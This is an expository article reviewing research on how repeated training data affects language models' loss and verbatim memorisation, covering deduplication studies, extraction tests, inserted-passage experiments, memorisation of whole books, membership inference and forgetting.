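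The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. In each run with repetition, 90 per cent of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10 per cent came from a separate pool of documents that each appeared R times. Because the share was fixed, a higher R meant a smaller pool. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, 690 million of them from the pool. At R = 10 the pool would hold 69 million different tokens, and at R = 1,000 only 690,000. They then measured the loss on 150 million tokens of held-out text and compared it with the loss from a run of the same size without repetition.

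For every model size, the loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million. These peak losses were 1.0 to 4.2 per cent higher than in the run without repetition.

This small rise in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six runs that had 20 tokens per parameter and no repetition, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

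loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

The loss curve never falls below 2.365 nats, however much compute a developer uses. The largest model's loss is only about 0.56 nats above that floor, so a 3 per cent rise in its total loss is a rise of about 15 per cent in the part that compute can reduce. Doubling the compute shrinks that part by only a fifth. At the worst repeat count, the smallest model reached a loss that a run without repetition would have reached with 19 per cent less compute. For the largest model, the figure was 33 per cent. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, they would have wasted about 10 per cent of the compute.

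### Why the harm peaks in the middle

Each document has peculiarities that don't reflect text in general. Their effects on a model's parameters tend to cancel out across many different documents, but they add up across copies of the same document.

Chudnovsky and colleagues showed this in linear regression. Their learner is given only some of the variables that determine the answer, so in each example it wrongly attributes the effect of the missing variables to the ones it has. In the formula for its error on new examples, r copies of an example contribute r², while r different examples would contribute r. Simulations of this simple model reproduced the peak.

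The harm peaks because it is roughly the number of repeated documents multiplied by the distortion each one causes, and R affects both. When R is low, many documents are repeated but each causes hardly any distortion. As R rises, the distortion per document at first grows faster than the number of documents shrinks, so the harm increases. Once the model can reproduce a document perfectly, its loss on that document is close to zero, the gradient nearly vanishes, and further copies change almost nothing. Raising R further then mainly reduces the number of repeated documents, so the harm falls. This fits an observation by Hernandez and colleagues, whose models did worst at about the point where their loss on the repeated text approached zero. Larger models probably memorise a document after fewer exposures, which would explain why their peak comes earlier.

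Hernandez and colleagues instead suspected that memorising the repeated text uses up much of the model's capacity. Arithmetic suggests that storage can't be the whole explanation. At the largest model's loss of about 4.3 bits per token, storing the worst pool of 4.5 million tokens would take about 20 million bits, or one bit for every 17 parameters.

The pool's size also helps to reconcile these results with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that training for four epochs on the same data works nearly as well as training on fresh data. Their model had about five unique tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, at its worst, had 76 parameters per token in the pool and trained on each token 155 times.

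The numbers may not apply to commercial models. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, against 70 billion for Apertus. Under the fitted trend, the worst repeat count falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. It would be about six for a 10-billion-parameter model and less than one for Apertus, which is impossible, so the trend cannot hold at that size. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting only once, with one model design, one corpus and one share of repeated text. They consider the shape of the curve reliable and the percentages estimates. They also did not test a mixture like that of a real corpus, where some documents have two copies and others have thousands.

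### When removing more duplicates makes things worse

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each and compared their scores on a set of standard tests. Deduplicating within each crawl worked clearly better than deduplicating across all 96 crawls, although it left five times as much text. They had expected deduplication across all crawls to produce the best corpus, but the model trained on it was barely better than one trained without deduplication.

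To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from 2013. The software had worked backwards from the newest crawl, so it had removed every 2013 page that also appeared in a later one, about 90 per cent of the text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on what was left, which contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Pages that people kept online for years tended to be better than pages with no later copy. They also tried removing repeated web addresses and repeated lines across all the crawls, and every version did worse than deduplication within each crawl.

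A lack of copies can be a sign of low quality on the web, but not for a book whose text appears in no other document, because a publisher or local author paid to print it.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. *DataComp-LM* supports a similar view, because its best corpus still contained many duplicates and trained good models. But these tests provide little evidence about the effects of heavy repetition itself. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2 per cent of the 20 trillion in the corpus, so a page with 50 copies in the corpus would appear in the sample about once. The test therefore mostly compared different selections of pages. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would expose the model to that page 50 times, which could do more harm.

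The benefit also depends on the corpus. *FineWeb2* (2025) tested deduplication in several languages and found gains that varied widely, with no clear link to how much text a language has. Even where the gain was small, giving documents extra weight according to how many duplicates they had had improved the models. Heavy deduplication can clearly help small specialised collections. *Primus* (2025) took 1.21 billion tokens of web text about cybersecurity and found that only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. A model trained on the deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a random sample of the original that was the same size but contained less information.

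The number of copies kept also matters for repeated passages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) had already found that MinHash alone did not work as well as removing repeated passages. Wang and colleagues compared several policies for how many copies to keep on FineWeb-Edu, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens for each one. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test how well a model answers factual questions.

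| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average of eight tests | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.9 | 25.9 | 78.8 |
| Whole documents only | 1.01 trillion | 51.5 | 27.7 | 77.9 |
| Also repeated passages, within shards | 937 billion | 52.8 | 28.7 | 78.1 |
| Also repeated lines, keeping one copy of each | 800 billion | 52.1 | 24.3 | 77.4 |
| Also repeated lines, copies kept by frequency and length | 905 billion | 52.9 | 28.1 | 78.9 |

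The differences in the average are small, and the test has the same weakness as FineWeb's, since 295 billion tokens are less than 5 per cent of the undeduplicated corpus. Still, keeping exactly one copy of every repeated line gave the lowest score on both tests of factual questions, lower even than no deduplication. One possible reason is that some repeated lines stated facts that the model needed more than one exposure to learn.

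## How the number of copies governs verbatim memorisation

Even after deduplication, a corpus contains some passages thousands of times and others only once. To measure how the number of copies affects verbatim memorisation, researchers need to distinguish memorised passages from ones that are merely easy to predict, and the standard test for this is extraction.

### Extraction

A researcher gives a base model the first part of a passage from its training text and checks whether the model continues it exactly. The opening and the continuation are often 50 tokens each. In the simplest version, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails, and a single misplaced comma counts as a failure. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies a 32-token version of the test to the Pythia family of open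 models and questions whether such a strict rule gives a robust definition of memorisation.

Probabilistic extraction gives a finer result. It is the chance that the model would produce the exact continuation if it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities:

p = P(token 1 | opening) × P(token 2 | opening, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | opening, tokens 1 to 49)

Researchers can calculate p without generating any text, because one run of the model over the whole passage gives all 50 probabilities. If each is 90 per cent, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent.

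Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if the model would reproduce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average. For a 50-token continuation, that requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token, or a loss of 0.2 bits. Ordinary text has a much higher loss. At 2.7 bits per token, the loss of the small Apertus test model, the model would reproduce a continuation of that length about once in 10^40 attempts.

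To check that the test could not succeed by chance, the researchers ran it on a novel published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting training data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a thousand trillion. That is a trillion times below the threshold, so the test is more likely to miss memorised text than to falsely detect memorisation.

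### Text that a model completes without an exact copy

A model can pass a test of verbatim memorisation even if the exact passage was not in its corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) showed this in *Train Once, Answer All* by repeating an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They collected 1,000 passages for which a model with 1.5 billion parameters could correctly produce 25 tokens from the 25 before. They then removed every exact occurrence of those passages from the corpus and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of them.

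Many of the passages were software licences or other standard text, such as a genealogy site's advert with a surname inserted. Versions with a different surname or year stayed in the corpus, and the new model presumably learned the wording from those.

Passages from books are usually more distinctive, but books contain quotations. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, from Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. They could extract text from only four small areas of the book, which held famous quotations that many web pages also reproduce, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

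### The first measurements

Lee and colleagues found that models trained on text containing duplicates copied more than 1 per cent of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Removing the duplicates cut this about tenfold. However, the experiment compared whole corpora, so it did not measure how much each extra copy adds to memorisation.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from language models and counted how often each training sequence appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about a thousand times as often as a sequence with one copy. If the models had reproduced sequences in proportion to their number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often.

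In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the openings of passages from their training data. The share of passages the models completed verbatim grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. On such a curve, going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as many percentage points as going from 1 to 10. The share also grew with the logarithm of the model's size and of the length of the opening.

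Kandpal and colleagues found that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies. They measured the probability of a particular sequence, which is the product of its token probabilities. If going from one copy to ten raises the probability of each token from 80 to 92 per cent, a 50-token sequence becomes about a thousand times as likely. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises more slowly than the number of copies, but they measured the share of passages that pass a yes-or-no test. Passages differ in difficulty, so they start to pass at different numbers of copies, and the share rises gradually.

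Inexact copies also contribute to memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some tokens changed. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from models' inputs, a fuzzy duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. Copies with more changes presumably contribute less. A deduplication filter that removes only identical text therefore leaves much of the memorisation in place.

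### Passages inserted up to 256 times

Kandpal et al. and Carlini et al. relied on passages that people had happened to copy. Such passages are often formulaic, so a model might complete them because they are easy to predict as well as because they are common. Wei et al. avoided this problem in their Hubble models by randomly assigning the number of copies of each text.

The researchers started with a deduplicated web corpus and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. They then assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies and scattered the copies through training as ordinary documents. The book passages were 1,000 characters long, roughly 170 words. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained a control model without the insertions for each of the four combinations. The inserted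 text made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus, and the models scored about as well as the controls on general tests.

The copy counts were random, so the texts with no copies are a fair comparison for the rest. One measure is the chance that an inserted text has a lower loss than one left out. At 50 per cent, comparing losses is no better than guessing which text was inserted, and at 100 per cent it always identifies the right one. The table shows the results for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from the least downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, and the biographies describe invented people.

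| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 73% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, models memorise almost nothing from a single copy of a book passage, and the smaller model memorises almost nothing from four. The 8-billion-parameter model reaches 73 per cent after 16 copies and the 1-billion-parameter model after 64, so the larger model needs about a quarter as many. The arrangement of the parameters matters much less than their number. When Wei and colleagues trained models of equal size with different numbers of layers (the successive stages of the calculation), those with more layers memorised only slightly more.

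The models memorised the biographies after fewer copies than they needed for the book passages, probably because the biographies contain email addresses and random identifiers, which a model can't predict without memorising them. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar effect when they added a marker to the end of ordinary dialogues. If the marker was a very rare token, they could detect some memorisation after one or four copies, but with other kinds of marker they found significant memorisation only after 16.

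The number of copies can also predict which texts a model will memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes tests on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. For a dataset of chatbot conversations with many duplicates, a classifier that used only the number of copies scored 96 per cent, on the table's 50-to-100 scale, at picking out the texts that a 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised. A classifier that used the loss scored 79 per cent.

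### Larger corpora and later copies

The same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. In nearly all of their tests, Wei and colleagues found that memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Training on the smaller corpus took 48,000 steps, so a text with 16 copies appeared about every 3,000 steps. Training on the larger corpus took 238,500 steps, so the text appeared about every 15,000. Between copies, the model trained on billions of tokens of other text, and each step changed the parameters that stored the passage.

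They conclude that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. If the relationship is exactly proportional, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one. The experiment used only a few copy counts and two corpus sizes, so it can show the direction of the effect but can't confirm that the relationship is exactly proportional.

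The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout training. In saved versions of the quarter-span models, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when insertion stopped and then declined.

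*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found, however, that much of the memorisation in a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters happened early in training. Both results can be right, because sequences that Pythia memorised from an ordinary corpus often have many copies, which would keep appearing until the end of training, whereas Wei and colleagues stopped supplying copies.

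### The choice of test

The number of copies needed before memorisation shows up depends on the test. Wei and colleagues found that their larger model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on passages it had never trained on. But when they gave it the first 50 tokens and asked for the next 100 exactly, four copies made no difference, and an effect appeared only at 16. This follows from the product formula, since four copies can make every token a little more likely and still leave 100 correct tokens in a row almost impossible. In a test with pairs of sentences that share a meaning, the models also began to assign a higher probability to the version from their training after four copies.

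How much a model appears to have memorised depends as much on the prompt as on the measure. After only 16 copies of a biography, the larger model almost always picked out the next detail when given all the earlier ones, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. It had stored the information but could retrieve much of it only when prompted with the wording that surrounded it in training.

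Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the identical copies with different rewordings. For a biography with 64 copies, for example, they had another model write 64 versions, each containing all the details. When they supplied every detail except one, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings picked the missing detail 89 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the model trained on exact copies. When they supplied only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. Rewordings make the content easier to recall from different prompts, instead of strengthening one sequence of words as identical copies do.

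Rewording did not help with exam questions. Models trained on reworded questions and answers from MMLU did no better than chance on the originals.

### One copy of a test question

A single copy can have a measurable effect when the test is sensitive enough. Wei and colleagues inserted questions and answers from several standard tests into the training data. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three of the tests: PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which ask a model to choose between possible answers about everyday situations. On a multiple-choice question, a slight fall in the right answer's loss can put it ahead of a wrong one. The training had little effect on other questions from the same tests, so the models had mostly memorised answers rather than improved at the tasks.

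The gain from a few copies is small. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted test questions into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies raised the score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

In the Hubble experiment, the test using ELLie, a set of questions about incomplete sentences, went wrong because many of the questions share the same first sentence and differ only in the second. Random assignment had given some questions no copies while giving nearly identical questions 16. The models trained with the insertions correctly answered more than half of the questions that had no copies, while the control models answered almost none. The nearly identical questions had worked as copies, much like the fuzzy duplicates that Shilov and colleagues studied.

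### Whole books

The inserted passages in these experiments are short, and the models are small by commercial standards. Cooper and colleagues tested how much of entire books larger models had memorised. They used 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They chose 100 at random. The other 100 included works by authors who were suing Meta and a mix of popular and obscure titles.

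The test moves a 100-token window through each book, starting at the first character and advancing ten characters at a time. For each window, it calculates the probability that the model would produce the second 50 tokens when given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

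Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent. But it had memorised a few books almost completely, which averages over many books hide.

| Book | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 1, 65 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 1.7% |
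| *On Liberty* | 23.1% | 73.1% | 90.8% | 7.9% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 8.7% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 56.9% | 72.6% | 84.2% | 5.6% |
| *Things Fall Apart* | 1.1% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| *Gone Girl* | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| *The Water Dancer* | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| *The Making of a Mediterranean Emirate* | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Coverage below 1 per cent is negligible. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it has 0.6 per cent coverage of Coates's novel *The Water Dancer*, so most of the largest Llama model's 0.9 per cent is probably the copyright notice and other standard text. The same is probably true of *The Making of a Mediterranean Emirate*, a scholarly history and the closest book in the table to the academic monographs that buyers have been looking for. Although it was in Books3, the model can reproduce hardly any of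 it.

Model size also has a large effect on memorisation. The two Llama 3.1 models trained on about the same 15 trillion tokens, but the larger one has memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and the smaller one hardly any.

Coverage of *Harry Potter* rose from 35 per cent in Llama 1 to 96 per cent in Llama 3.1. Their largest models in the table are almost the same size, but Llama 3.1 trained on roughly ten times as much text. If the number of copies had stayed the same, the larger corpus should have diluted them, as in the Hubble experiment, and Llama 3.1 should have memorised less. One plausible reason for the rise is that a larger crawl also brings in more copies and quotations of a famous book. Meta has not published the corpus, so nobody outside the company can count them. If that explanation is right, a growing corpus mainly dilutes books that have no other copies.

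How much of a book can be extracted also depends on the length of the opening given to the model. Cooper and colleagues could extract 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the largest Llama 3.1 model with a 50-token opening, and nearly 80 per cent with an 800-token opening. For some other books, they could extract very little even with the longest openings.

High coverage does not necessarily mean a model can write out a book from start to finish, because each window begins with 50 tokens of the real text. The same model could do this for *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words and had it continue from its own output, using a search method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they supplied the next chapter heading each time. The result was nearly identical to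 the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

### The missing name and the nine old books

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) compared how well ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose parameters are not public, had memorised books of different popularity. Its test, called name cloze, removes the only name from a short passage of a novel and asks the model to supply it. Someone who doesn't know the book has almost no chance of guessing correctly. GPT-4 supplied the right name 98 per cent of the time for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 per cent for the first *Harry Potter* book. The models did better on books whose passages appeared more often on the web.

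Name cloze is easier to pass than extraction because the model has to produce only one word, not a whole passage. It can therefore detect weaker memories, but a high score doesn't show that the model could reproduce the text.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) studied verbatim memorisation in Llama's base models in *Memorization*. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had it continue from its own output, 30 tokens at a time. The resulting text was very close to the whole book.

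They then tested Llama 3.1 on nine books from Project Gutenberg. At each point in a book, they supplied 500 tokens of the real text and scored how closely the model's next 30 tokens matched the original, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The median score for *Alice* was 1. Cooper and colleagues, who supplied 50 tokens, had found a coverage of only 49 per cent for the same book.

Ma and colleagues measured popularity by the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review website. Five of the nine books had median scores above 0.4, including *The Time Machine* and *Peter Pan*, which have hundreds of thousands of ratings. The other four scored below 0.2. Project Gutenberg added two of these after the training data ended, so the model had probably never trained on them. Of the other two, *Rosin the Beau* had two ratings and *Science and Medieval Thought* had none. Ma and colleagues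 could not tell whether the model had trained on these two books without memorising them or had never trained on them.

### Popularity or copies

A popular book has more copies online than an obscure one, more pages that quote it, and far more pages that discuss its plot and characters. These discussions could help a model memorise the text, because knowing the characters and events makes each sentence easier to predict. The studies of whole books can't separate these effects, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how many copies of each book were in the training data.

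The Hubble experiment can separate the effect of a book's popularity from the effect of its number of copies, at least for small models. Wei and colleagues took passages from Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100, and inserted both kinds equally often in the training data. They expected the models to memorise the popular books better, because the web corpus would contain more discussion of them. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference. The 8-billion-parameter model could reproduce slightly more of the popular books and gave their text a slightly higher probability.

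Some of the results for whole books also fit the number of copies online better than they fit popularity. *Gone Girl* sold millions of copies, but its publisher still controls the text, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has memorised about 2 per cent of it. The same model has memorised 91 per cent of *On Liberty*, a philosophical essay from 1859 that many websites reproduce in full. In the study by Ma and colleagues, *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the five books with high scores, although it had only 344 ratings. It is an ancient religious text, now out of copyright, and websites about religion often reproduce such texts.

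With openings of up to 800 tokens, Cooper and colleagues could extract most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the largest Llama 3.1 model. With the standard 50 tokens, they could extract less than 1 per cent of his novel *The Water Dancer* and nothing from his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. The longer openings account for some of the difference, but *We Were Eight Years in Power* also collects essays that The Atlantic had already published, so much of its text was on the web before the book came out.

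These comparisons are observational, and each relies on a guess at the number of copies. The Hubble result is stronger evidence because the insertions were randomised, but it covers only short passages and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Popular books had no advantage in the smaller model and a barely visible one in the larger, so the advantage may grow with model size. The models that have memorised whole novels are about nine times the size of the larger Hubble model, and discussion of a book may do more to help them memorise its wording.

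## Why a document read once leaves a weak trace

A model sees a unique book about once during training, and in the Hubble experiment, tests found almost no trace of a book passage that appeared only once. Training on a passage always changes the parameters a little, though, so whether the model remembers the passage depends on how remembering is defined.

### Trace, recognition and recall

A language model's memory of a text comes in three grades. The weakest is a trace, where the model's loss on the text is slightly lower than if the text had not been in the corpus. The next is recognition, where the model gives the true version of a statement a higher probability than a false one. The strongest is recall, where the model produces the content when the prompt doesn't contain it.

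Suppose a model gives "1803" a probability of 0.11 per cent as the year of the Aldercote fire if its training data includes the old county history, and 0.10 per cent if it doesn't. The increase is a trace of the history. If it puts "1803" ahead of "1813", the model also recognises the date. The model recalls the date only if it outputs "1803" when asked for the year. A text is weakly encoded when it has left a trace but the model can't recall it.

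The same three grades apply to memory for wording, and Wei and colleagues tested their Hubble models for each. A model can have a lower loss on text it was trained on without being able to reproduce that text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text without duplicates. In some cases, a simple cut-off on the loss separated training text from other text with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the model could not complete any training sequence.

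### One book in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

A book of 100,000 tokens is one part in 150 million of a corpus of 15 trillion. Split into training sequences, or windows, of about 8,000 tokens, the book fills roughly a dozen, which shuffling scatters through the run. If each batch holds 16.8 million tokens, as in the later part of Apertus's training, the run takes about 900,000 steps and the book's windows are about 75,000 steps apart on average. The model processes these windows one at a time, so when it predicts the seventh, it can use only what the first six left in its parameters.

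Each window shares its training step with about 2,000 others, which might contain recipes, computer code and football reports. Because the step averages their losses, the book's window supplies only about one two-thousandth of the gradient:

change in a parameter = −learning rate × (slope from window 1 + … + slope from window 2,000) ÷ 2,000

Developers keep the learning rate small because the slope describes the loss accurately only near the parameters' current values. A step large enough to store one window's wording would also make large changes to parameters that the model uses for the other 1,999 windows in the batch.

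*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* splits a training step into the contributions of individual texts. The effect of each contribution on a chosen passage is:

change in the passage's loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the passage's loss changes when the parameters move, and update size is how far the passage's contribution moves them. Alignment is 1 if the parameters move in exactly the direction that lowers the passage's loss, 0 if they move at right angles to it, and −1 if they move the opposite way. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, passages the model never memorised had an alignment of about 0.18 with the updates from their own copies. Memorised passages with more than five copies reached 0.3 to 0.4. Training on a passage therefore moves the parameters partly in a direction that lowers its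 loss, but much of the movement doesn't.

### What one exposure is worth

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of a single exposure. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had trained on 4 trillion tokens before a final stage of 50 billion. They reran the final stage with 7,814 documents replacing some of the original text. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair matched for source, length and difficulty. They then compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order everywhere else.

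Among the 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once, the inserted document's loss fell by 0.022 nats per token more than its partner's. Its loss fell further in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect is real, but it raises the probability of a typical token by only about 2 per cent. A 50-token continuation becomes about three times as likely, so one that the model would have produced once in 10^40 attempts would now appear three times in 10^40.

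An effect this small is rarely enough to identify a particular document. The main test caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those left out, even though the researchers had a nearly identical model for comparison. When the test used only the trained model's loss, the chance of ranking an inserted document above one left out was 52 per cent, and guessing would give 50. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes more elaborate tests, which compare a model with many others trained for the purpose. In these tests, the chance of ranking a training document above one left out stayed below 70 per cent for models of every size that made one pass over their data.

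A book's length would probably not make it much easier to detect. Scoring the first 4,096 tokens of a scientific paper worked much better than scoring the first 16, but scoring the rest added almost nothing. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were the easiest to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test caught 52 per cent of these posts but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers, which are more like scholarly books.

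Some of a model's apparent memory of a document comes from other documents of the same kind. About 90 per cent of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. The model's loss fell by 0.042 nats per token on arXiv papers they had left out, and by a further 0.023 on the ones they had inserted. Most of the improvement on an inserted paper therefore came from the other papers.

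Part of the trace is also specific to the form of the text. In a small side experiment, the researchers inserted papers as source markup, then measured the loss on text extracted from the finished PDFs. About a third of the effect carried over. Some of a scanned book's trace would presumably be specific to its stray hyphens and misread letters in the same way.

### How later training overwrites the trace

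In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learned individual facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed training earlier OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted some passages once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the phrase that completed a test sentence. The test sentence was copied from the passage, reworded it, or required the model to combine several of its statements.

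After each exposure the probability jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The jump was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the sentence that combined statements. The gain shrank quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the peak erased between 14 and 26 percentage points of the gain. At 25 points, a model would keep about half of the gain after 100 steps and a quarter after 1,000.

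Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate when the gain would reach zero. For exact sentences inserted ten times into the training of a model that had already seen 500 billion tokens, the estimate was about 100 billion more tokens, or 25,000 steps. Estimates for other conditions ranged from about 70 billion tokens to just over a trillion. These are long extrapolations from 1,500 steps of observation, and they concern passages with ten exposures, so the gain from one could disappear sooner. If anything like 25,000 steps applied to a run of 900,000, a book's windows would have lost their effect by the end unless they fell in roughly the last 3 per cent. A fact that appeared more than 25,000 steps apart would start from scratch each time. The experiment measured probabilities, not the models' answers, so it shows how a trace grows and fades but not when recall begins.

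With batches one sixteenth the size, each passage made up more of its step and produced a bigger jump, but the extrapolated gain ran out after about 3 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The difference is much smaller in steps, at about 11,000 against 25,000. Forgetting seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, so with large batches each exposure produces a smaller jump, but the gain lasts through more text.

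Banaei and colleagues saw the same decay in real documents. They compared the two runs at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. An inserted document kept 68 per cent of its peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true figures are lower, because the first checkpoint came on average about 500 steps after an exposure and missed the real peak.

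Training on football reports can damage a memory of Aldercote because both use the same parameters. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) attribute the loss of rare facts to updates from dissimilar text. They tested models on the atomic numbers of chemical elements, grouped by how often each element appeared in the corpus. For the rarest group, a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17 per cent right. A version that fetched a small block of extra parameters according to each document's topic, so that only documents on similar topics updated a given block, got 83 per cent. The fetched block was about a tenth of the model's size, but the whole bank of blocks was much larger, so extra storage may explain part of the gain.

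Forgetting does not always erase what the parameters held. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a finished model that learned twenty facts one after another. For earlier facts on which the model now failed every question, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. It could still use facts given in the prompt. The later facts seem to have interfered with the earlier ones without destroying the model's ability to answer questions.

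When Banaei and colleagues turned both of their models into assistants using the institute's full recipe, 89 per cent of the average effect remained. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further fine-tuning caused about four times less forgetting of examples already familiar to the base model than of unfamiliar ones. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), mixing pretraining text back in during fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, but some remains however much text is replayed, because the model's capacity is limited.

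### Room for one book but not for a million

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be predicted by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits at 11 bits per token. They calculated the number of bits stored as the size of the data minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. As they added sequences, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 sequences.

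Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and measured 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a different small model stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all of these estimates, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

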